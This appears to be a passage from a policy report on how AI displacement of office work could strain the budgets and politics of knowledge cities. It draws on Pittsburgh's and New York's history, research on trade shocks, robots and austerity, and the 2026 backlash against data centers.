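Universities and hospitals replaced much of the income that steel had provided in Pittsburgh. The University of Pittsburgh, Carnegie Mellon University and the medical center UPMC bring in money from outside the region through federal research grants, tuition and health insurance. They also attract young graduates, as Raleigh's universities do.

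However, the new employers do less for the city's budget than for its economy. Universities and nonprofit hospitals are largely exempt from property tax and don't pay the payroll tax that Pittsburgh introduced during its financial distress. The city's 1 percent income tax applies only to residents, so the city collects $800 a year from a hospital manager who earns $80,000 and lives there. If the manager lives in a suburb, the city collects a flat $52 a year. This helps explain why Pittsburgh ran out of money two decades after the mills closed, when the new economy was already growing.

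Pensions remained a problem for Pittsburgh, which avoided a state takeover of its pension funds in 2010 by pledging them about $735 million of parking tax revenue over 31 years. The recovery also did not reach every nearby town. Braddock, Clairton and Duquesne, small mill towns outside the city, entered the state's program for distressed governments between 1988 and 1991 and stayed in it for more than 20 years.

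A city that depends on knowledge work would find it hard to copy Pittsburgh, because Pittsburgh's new employers relied on knowledge work too. If AI took over much of that work, universities and research companies might also hire fewer people. Hospitals are a safer source of jobs because they need staff at the bedside, but many of those jobs pay much less than the office jobs that support New York's budget.

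### New York and the internet

New York City's economy and tax revenue grew as the internet spread, although some writers in the 1990s had expected it to empty large cities because office workers could work from anywhere. The technology writer George Gilder dismissed big cities as leftovers of the industrial age. New York had seemed especially exposed because it had so many corporate back offices and media companies, according to the Manhattan Institute's *How the Internet Changed New York City*.

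Finance was one reason, because Wall Street banks earned fees for raising money for internet companies. Wall Street's bonus pool grew 49 percent in 1999 and 44 percent in 2000, and the city announced a record surplus. Internet shares began to collapse in 2000, and the bust worsened the economic damage from the September 11 attacks. Employment in health care and social services also grew strongly, for reasons that had little to do with the internet.

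The internet was another reason. It let companies move routine work to cheaper places, but people still had to do the work. It also let bankers, lawyers and editors serve more clients from one office, which made their time more valuable and gave them reasons to stay close to each other.

The internet made widespread remote work possible, and when remote work spread in 2020, offices emptied and lost value. Forecasters who expected this in the 1990s were partly right, but about 25 years early.

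Finance could help New York again, and the Manhattan Institute expects the city to gain from share sales by AI companies, though those gains could disappear as quickly as the profits of 2000 did. An aging population will also keep adding health care jobs. But AI may weaken the third protection, because the internet carried work from one person to another, while an AI model can do some of the work itself. New York's experience is a good reason to distrust forecasts of sudden collapse, but a weaker guide to what happens if employers need fewer people.

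### How knowledge cities differ from factory towns

Angelo reported that Bhaskar Chakravorti of Tufts University expects a "wired belt" of knowledge cities to follow the Rust Belt. Knowledge cities differ from the Rust Belt in several ways that matter for public budgets.

Graduates move more readily than factory workers, and many in New York rent their homes. The Manhattan Institute argues that Detroit and Pittsburgh suffered for so long partly because many car workers and steelworkers owned houses, which tied them to the region. Renters can leave when their lease ends, and well-paid workers can live on savings while they look for a good job elsewhere.

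Moving to a similar job elsewhere is better for the workers, but its effect on the city they leave is mixed. A lawyer who finds such a job in Dallas avoids years of low income, and New York does not have to support an unemployed household. But New York loses the lawyer's taxes and still owes the same debts and pensions. If a city owes $10 billion and has a million residents, each resident's share is $10,000. If a tenth of them leave, it rises to about $11,100. The burden on the remaining taxpayers grows even more when the people who leave pay more tax than average.

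**New York's employers are varied, but many do similar work.** Autor and colleagues found that import competition did the most damage in areas with few industries, although the evidence for this difference was inconclusive. New York has banks, law firms, publishers, hospitals and universities, so it should cope better than a town with one factory. But unlike Chinese imports, which competed with particular industries, AI competes with people doing particular tasks. Banks, law firms and publishers all employ people to read, write and analyze, and could cut those jobs at the same time. Hospitals and schools offer better protection because much of their work is physical or involves caring for people.

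AI may spread faster than Chinese manufacturing competition did. China's share of world manufacturing exports took more than 20 years to rise from 3 to nearly 18 percent, and the effect on factory jobs kept growing until about 2015. Mustafa Suleyman, who leads AI at Microsoft, thinks AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs within about 18 months. Hiring data do not yet show losses like that. If they did happen, cities would have little time to reduce staff through retirement and would probably need layoffs or emergency borrowing.

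Slow decline is dangerous because officials can keep putting off hard choices. Detroit hired staff during the 1990s boom and later had to cut those jobs. New York City, whose reserves shrank in fiscal 2026, may be making a similar mistake.

House prices in New York and San Francisco have further to fall than they did in Detroit, but more people are waiting to buy. Feler and Senses estimate that a 1 percent fall in household income lowered house values by 3.7 percent. If that held in New York or San Francisco, where homes supply a good deal of the property tax base, falling prices could eventually cost more than the lost income tax. Few people wanted to move to Detroit even when its houses became cheap, but many want to live in New York and cannot afford to, so lower prices should attract some of them. New residents who earned less would keep the homes occupied, though the city would collect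 less tax from each.

**Office work that moves into data centers creates few jobs there.** When car makers moved plants from Detroit to its suburbs or the South, workers could follow them, and another American government could tax their wages. North Carolina's furniture workers could not follow their jobs to China, but people in China did earn wages from those jobs. A New York analyst whose work moves to servers in Loudoun County would gain little by following it. In this respect, a city losing office work is worse off than Detroit was.

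Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, is more hopeful. Angelo reported that Slok told clients cheap parts from China helped American manufacturers raise the real value of their output by 50 percent between 2001 and 2024, and that AI is already helping people start businesses. Both points may be right for the country, but factory employment fell over those years, and North Hickory could not tax growth elsewhere.

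New businesses give knowledge cities a better chance of recovering than factory towns had, because founders tend to start companies where they already live and can hire graduates. But those companies may use AI from the beginning. A firm that needs five people instead of 50 rents a small office, and its city collects income tax from only five employees.

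## How voters respond when jobs and public services decline

A shrinking local economy can change how people vote when they lose their jobs or fear they will, and when they pay higher taxes or lose a benefit or bus route they relied on. In a factory town, both often happened to the same people. In a knowledge city, the analyst whose work goes to a data center and the family whose housing aid the city cuts to balance its budget probably live in different neighborhoods and may vote for different candidates.

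### Import competition and American elections

In *Importing Political Polarization?*, Autor, Dorn and colleagues (2020) studied congressional elections from 2002 to 2016, measuring exposure to Chinese imports much as the research on local economies did. Between 2002 and 2010, the chance of electing a Republican rose 11.8 percentage points more in a district at the 75th percentile of exposure than in one at the 25th. The effect lasted through 2016.

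The Republican vote share did not clearly change. Republicans seem to have gained votes in close races and lost some in safe districts, which won them more seats. Turnout rose 2.6 points more in the more exposed district. Donors on the left and the right gave more money there, but moderate donors did not clearly give more.

The same kind of comparison between counties gives the Republican candidate about 1 extra point in both the 2008 and 2016 presidential elections. In a related paper, the economists calculated that if Chinese imports had grown half as much, Hillary Clinton would have won Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin, and therefore the 2016 election. The calculation assumes that imports affected the race only by shifting votes in the places they hit.

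Conservative Republicans gained in counties with a white, non-Hispanic majority. In other counties, liberal Democrats gained, mostly by replacing moderate Democrats, and their chance of winning rose 21.5 points more where exposure was higher. New York City and San Francisco have no white, non-Hispanic majority, so they may not turn right as the Rust Belt did. But only 62 of the 432 districts had no white majority, and Autor and colleagues warn that splitting the data this way raises the risk of a false result.

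Many of Autor and colleagues' estimates, including the 11.8 points, are only just distinguishable from chance. A 2016 paper by Che and colleagues found the opposite for presidential elections, with Republicans doing worse in exposed counties. Autor and colleagues reply that the paper covers earlier years and mixes races with and without a sitting president running. Their results for congressional vote shares are close to Che's.

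They also can't show how much of the effect came from lost jobs and how much from strained local budgets, which may have left residents competing for public money.

### Robots and the radical right in Europe

European researchers have measured the risk to individual workers instead of whole districts. Anelli, Colantone and Stanig (2021), in *Individual vulnerability to industrial robot adoption increases support for the radical right*, used a person's education and other characteristics to estimate which jobs that person would probably have held before robots spread. They combined this with how easily machines could do those jobs and how quickly the person's country was installing robots. Past job patterns are a better guide to risk than current jobs, because someone who has already lost a factory job to a robot may now hold one that looks safe.

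In elections between the late 1990s and 2016, a voter three-quarters of the way up the exposure ranking was 3.5 percentage points more likely to vote for a radical-right party than one a quarter of the way up, according to Bocconi University, where the three researchers worked. That is a large gap, since average support for these parties was about 5 percent. It ranged from about 3 points in Lombardy in 2006 to 6.5 points in northern France in 2002. More exposed people were also less satisfied with democracy and less likely to have a permanent contract.

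The finding held after the researchers accounted for hostility to immigrants, worry about social status, traditional values and globalization. But the study measures predicted risk, so it does not show how an actual layoff affects a person's vote. Most of these countries also have several parties, so an angry voter there can choose a new one more easily than an American can.

Some voters may simply punish whoever is in power. Van Overbeke (2024), in *It's the robots, stupid?*, found that workers at risk of automation in 20 European countries were more likely to vote against their government. The effect was weaker among people with more education or a permanent contract. If American office workers behaved the same way, they would react less strongly than factory workers did, at least while they still had some protection.

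### Benefit cuts and Brexit

The best evidence on cuts to public support comes from Britain, where a new government began cutting welfare in 2010. Average district welfare spending per person fell 23.4 percent after inflation in five years. The cuts ranged from 6.2 to 46.3 percent across districts and were deepest in the poorest areas.

Fetzer (2019), in *Did Austerity Cause Brexit?*, compared how support for the UK Independence Party (UKIP), which wanted to leave the European Union, changed after each benefit cut in districts that were more and less exposed to it. Austerity raised UKIP's vote share by between 3.5 and 11.9 points. Areas that voted for UKIP also tended to vote Leave in the 2016 referendum, so Fetzer estimates that support for Leave would have been at least 6 points lower without the cuts. Leave won with 51.9 percent, so a third of that effect would have been enough to change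 the result.

Fetzer also followed individuals through a survey of about 40,000 households. Some tenants in social housing, for example, lost part of their benefit because the government decided they had a spare bedroom. After the cut, they became more likely to support UKIP and to say public officials did not care about them. Because this compares the same people before and after, differences between poor and rich districts cannot easily explain the change.

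The link between UKIP votes and the referendum result is much less certain because it rests on a rough calculation. Other economists, including Alesina and colleagues, have found little sign that voters punish governments for austerity. Fetzer thinks elections are too infrequent for their results alone to settle the matter, which is why the survey is important. In a reply to critics, Fetzer (2019) says that one of them denied there had been any austerity and asked for the paper to be retracted. That objection is weak because real welfare spending per person fell by about 16 percent.

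People with few qualifications had been falling behind for years before austerity, while the welfare state made up part of their loss. The cuts removed that help, but Fetzer doesn't claim they created the discontent. If a city that depends on knowledge work cut aid during a wave of layoffs, it would likewise be removing help just as more people needed it.

The parallel is limited because these were cuts to cash benefits, while a city that lost tax revenue would mostly cut services such as buses, parks and housing. Local governments hit by Chinese imports did cut welfare and housing most, but no study of comparable quality links those cuts to votes. British voters also directed some of their anger at the EU, which had not made the cuts. The Leave campaign blamed immigration for hospital closures and promised to spend Britain's EU contributions on health care. Voters in an American city could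 likewise blame the mayor, the state or AI companies, whatever actually caused the shortfall.

### Whether office workers would react the same way

Well-paid workers do not yet fear AI as much as factory workers feared imports. In a 2026 poll that Semafor reported, four in 10 Americans earning $100,000 or more expected AI to improve their jobs, compared with 19 percent of those earning less than $50,000.

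European studies reach conflicting conclusions about the political views of workers in occupations that AI can affect. *The Political Economy of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found that exposed workers in Western Europe were less likely to support redistribution, the left or the populist right, and more likely to support the mainstream right. It suggests this is because they expect higher pay. *How does AI automation impact workers’ political behaviour?* covers 26 European countries and reports more support for the radical right among exposed workers, partly because they wrongly blame migrants and trust politicians less.

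The conflict probably arises because "exposed" covers both workers whom AI makes more productive and workers it makes unnecessary. In *The Political Effects of the AI Revolution*, Knotz (2025) measured exposure separately from complementarity, or how well AI complements a worker. People with high exposure and high complementarity were less likely to support redistribution and right-wing populists, although that effect has weakened over the past two decades. This suggests that a lawyer who uses AI to take on more clients will vote differently from one whom AI has replaced. But most of the surveys date from before employers could replace many office workers, so they include few people who have been replaced.

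Inglese (2025), in *From Aspiration to Disillusion?*, used ChatGPT's release in late 2022 to try to isolate the effect of AI's threat to jobs. The study followed British students and graduates from 2017 to 2024 and compared fields of study by how much their job prospects depended on tasks that AI can do. After the release, support for redistribution rose in more exposed fields relative to less exposed ones, by about 0.02 points on a five-point scale for a typical difference in exposure. One of the three exposure measures also showed a small gain for the Labour Party, and none showed a clear gain for the right-wing party Reform UK. These preliminary results suggest a tiny shift to the left.

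Losing a profession may matter politically even when the worker is financially secure. Jacobs (2026), in *What is Work For?*, surveyed 8,234 working-age adults in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India. About three-quarters of workers valued their jobs mainly for purpose, community or status, and high earners were as likely to do so as low earners. When these workers expected AI to harm jobs in their industry, they were especially likely to see the political system as "rigged." One in five would not leave their job for a guaranteed income, even one worth 120 percent of their salary. If these findings hold, generous benefits would reduce the anger but not remove it. However, a single survey can't rule out another explanation, that pessimists expect the worst from both AI and politics.

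Experiments give some support to the idea that fear of job loss can affect political attitudes even without actual job loss. In the University of Vienna's *Perceiving AI as a 'job killer' negatively influences attitudes towards democracy*, researchers told some people in Britain and the United States that AI replaces jobs, and these people then expressed less trust in democratic institutions. The experiments don't show how long the effect lasts or whether it changes how people vote.

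There is good evidence that economic loss can change how people vote, but only weak evidence on which way displaced professionals would go. In large American cities, a move to the left within the Democratic Party seems more likely than a turn to the radical right. That judgment is based mainly on one part of the trade study and on the small effects Inglese found.

### Could exposed suburbs decide elections?

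Bhaskar Chakravorti of Tufts University told Angelo that displaced knowledge workers could build a formidable political movement, since they write well, use LinkedIn and know how to reach their representatives. A *Financial Times* column, as summarized by AI Directory, makes a similar argument about suburbs. It places about one-sixth of the jobs at risk in seven swing states, and names Bucks County in Pennsylvania, Gwinnett County in Georgia and Maricopa County in Arizona.

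The seven states usually called swing states have one-sixth of the country's at-risk jobs, slightly less than their share of the population (about 18 percent).

A rough calculation shows how much displaced workers could matter there. One-sixth of the Tufts index's 9.3 million jobs is 1.55 million. If those losses were proportional to population, Pennsylvania would lose about 326,000 jobs and Wisconsin about 148,000. If one in 10 displaced workers switched parties, all in the same direction, each switch would move the margin by two votes, because one party would lose a vote and the other would gain it.

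| State | Jobs lost | Change in the margin | Presidential margin in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pennsylvania | 326,000 | 65,000 | 120,000 |
| Wisconsin | 148,000 | 30,000 | 29,000 |

Displaced workers could thus decide a very close state, even without the votes of their families, neighbors and colleagues. But they would have to shift their votes in the same direction, and partisanship makes that difficult. *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2026) reports that North Americans' beliefs about AI's economic effects already tend to follow political divides.

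Leicht, in *AI & Jobs*, writes that AI most threatens urban and younger workers, who mostly vote for Democrats. Many of them live in places that Democrats win easily, so their anger might affect party primaries and city elections more than presidential elections. All of this is conjecture, because nobody has yet linked AI layoffs in a particular place to a change in how people there voted.

### The fight over data centers

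In a Quinnipiac poll from March 2026, 65 percent of Americans opposed building an AI data center in their community (Quorum Report, *Poll finds 65 percent of Americans oppose construction of data centers*, 2026). The pollsters offered opponents three possible reasons, and 72 percent chose electricity costs, 64 percent water use and 41 percent noise. The list did not include tax breaks, so the poll doesn't measure how many people object to them.

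Later polls found similar or greater opposition. Gallup found seven in 10 opposed in May and only 7 percent strongly in favor, The Washington Times (2026) reported. TechRadar (2026) reported that an August poll for Heatmap Pro found 75 percent of registered voters opposed, and that strong support had dropped from 13 to 4 percent in a year. Pollsters ask different questions, so the change within one survey is better evidence of a trend. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) found that opposition rose 12 points in about four months, to 61 percent, while people's views of AI in general did not change.

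That suggests that people dislike having the buildings nearby more than they dislike what the machines do. The Salata Institute's *On data centers, local vibes matter more than electricity prices* (2026) similarly reports polling in which worries about life in the community outweighed worries about power bills. The opposition is therefore weak evidence of how voters would respond to AI layoffs.

Data centers were an issue in a few races in November 2025. Georgia voters replaced two Republicans on the state's utility commission with Democrats after a campaign about rising power bills. In Virginia, Democrat John McAuliff campaigned heavily on data centers and won a House of Delegates district that includes part of Loudoun County.

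In the spring of 2026, Maine's legislature passed a temporary statewide moratorium on large data centers, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it because it made no exception for a project planned at a former paper mill in Jay. She did not object to a moratorium in principle. In a town that has lost its mill, even a data center's small staff and tax payments can look valuable. Maine voters approved three local six-month moratoriums in November.

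Those were among the local votes that Bonatesta (2026) counted for the election site Ballotpedia in *Voters favored limiting data center development*. On November 3, voters in 40 of 41 contests chose the side that favored limits. They approved five full bans and 12 partial ones, and refused to rezone land in Wilmington, Ohio, for data centers. Voters in Perry, Ohio, required developers of very large data centers seeking certain tax incentives to give the community financial guarantees. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a review requirement for large developments.

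Nine of the 41 measures were non-binding, and the places that voted are not typical, because a measure usually reaches the ballot after residents have organized against a project. Even so, it is remarkable that voters favored limits in 40 of the 41, after doing so in all six earlier contests of 2026.

Clayton Tucker became the first Democrat since 1986 to win election as Texas agriculture commissioner, and credited the victory to a promise to fight data centers. Tucker told the Associated Press that ranchers everywhere were worried about their water, in a report carried by ABC News, *Data centers took a beating in the midterm elections* (2026). Democrats also won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia, which all have many data centers.

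Campaigns spent more than $380 million on television ads that mentioned data centers, and Democrats spent over three times as much as Republicans. The research project Data Center Watch found that 32 of 34 winning governors supported tighter rules, and 12 supported bans or moratoriums.

It is unclear how many votes the issue moved. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) notes that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who had lost by the time it published had records that favored AI. But Republicans in general favored data centers more than Democrats did, and it was a bad year for Republicans everywhere. Comparing the losers with Republicans who kept their seats would be more informative. Aronoff's *Did Data Centers Make the Difference for Democrats?* (2026) argues that the issue mattered in one surprise Democratic win, in New Jersey's 2nd congressional district.

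In a July Quinnipiac poll, 74 percent of Pennsylvania voters opposed a local data center, and only 24 percent approved of how Governor Josh Shapiro was handling the issue (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026; Food & Water Watch, *New Polling Finds Majority of Pennsylvanians Oppose Data Centers*, 2026). Shapiro then announced tougher rules and still won reelection. He and his Republican opponent each ran ads attacking the other's past support for data centers (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). The Associated Press reported that data centers were not a top issue for most voters. The issue probably helped Democrats in some close races, mainly by giving them a concrete example of rising costs.

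### Who wants what

| Group | What it gains or loses | What it is likely to want |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge cities | Lose tax on wages and offices; some gain AI companies' staff | State permission to tax AI, and more state aid |
| Host-county governments | Collect property tax on servers | New projects, and control over their own rates |
| State treasuries | Give up sales tax on servers, but spend less on school aid | Smaller exemptions, taxes on electricity |
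| Homeowners near data centers | May pay less property tax, but face noise and fear higher power bills | Limits on building, or a local vote |
| Building trades | Gain construction jobs | Steady approvals |
| Technology firms | Need land, power and predictable taxes | To keep exemptions, and one set of rules |

Homeowners and their county government can disagree about data centers. In Loudoun County, data center revenue keeps property taxes lower, which gives homeowners who want fewer data centers a reason to hesitate. Homeowners in a town without data centers have no such revenue to lose. This may explain why bans pass easily in small towns while Loudoun's supervisors have put off a decision on stopping projects.

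Building trades unions have long been part of the Democratic coalition, and a moratorium on data center construction would cost their members work, though the unions' interest lasts only while building continues. Democratic governors who promised limits will therefore have to choose between the unions and the supporters who want those limits.

Knowledge cities have the least in common with the other regions. A data center ban in rural Ohio would bring no revenue to New York, which would gain more from taxing the AI services its companies buy. If limits on data centers spread widely enough to make compute scarce, AI would become more expensive and employers would have less reason to replace workers with it. Limits in only a few states would mostly move construction elsewhere.

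### Which demands are likely to succeed

Limits on building data centers are the most likely result. Opponents live close to the projects, have a clear demand and keep winning, and local governments can act without Congress. The University of Virginia's *Data Center Opinion Monitor* (2026) estimates that public opposition has already stalled or blocked more than $100 billion of projects. Maine's veto shows that a single project with local support can stop a statewide ban, so conditions on power, water and local consent will probably be more common than long moratoriums. This forecast is wrong if fewer than three states have adopted new statewide limits by the end of 2027.

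States will probably also compete less through tax breaks. Smaller exemptions benefit both state treasuries and people who dislike data centers, and each state risks less by cutting its exemptions as its rivals cut theirs. Wisconsin's governor-elect, David Crowley, took a harder line under pressure from a Republican opponent and now wants to abolish the state's sales tax exemption for data centers. Dan Diorio of the Data Center Coalition, an industry group, responds that host communities could miss out on tax revenue and company payments. If construction slumped and states that cut their exemptions in 2026 restored them to attract scarce projects, the competition would only have paused.

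States are more likely than the federal government to tax AI soon. Democrats will control Congress from January 2027, but President Trump, who has accused communities that block data centers of choosing poverty, can veto a tax until January 2029. Business customers will resist state taxes, as they did in Maryland and Washington State. Many well-paid workers expect AI to help them, so they may not yet support taxing it. Budget shortfalls in New York or California could quickly change that. If a federal tax on AI revenue passed before 2029, it would show that federal opposition was weaker than it looks.

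Federal aid to knowledge cities is the least likely outcome. These cities are rich, most senators represent states without one, and Congress usually reserves such aid for national emergencies. Aid to displaced workers has better prospects because it would reach programmers in Bucks County as well as Manhattan. Senators Mark Warner, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, have already proposed requiring companies to report layoffs caused by AI. The reports would cost the government little and provide some evidence for later aid requests. If Congress replaced cities' lost tax revenue while national unemployment was low, this forecast would have underestimated the cities' influence.

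Displaced office workers and opponents of data centers could form an alliance, because both could blame the same companies. They could most easily unite around taxes on AI companies' revenue or electricity, which could pay for worker programs and lower power bills. Beyond that their aims conflict, since a city that depended on such a tax would want the industry to keep growing. The two groups hardly overlap now. Their causes would be starting to merge if opposition to data centers began to rise fastest in places with many AI layoffs and candidates there won by campaigning on both issues.
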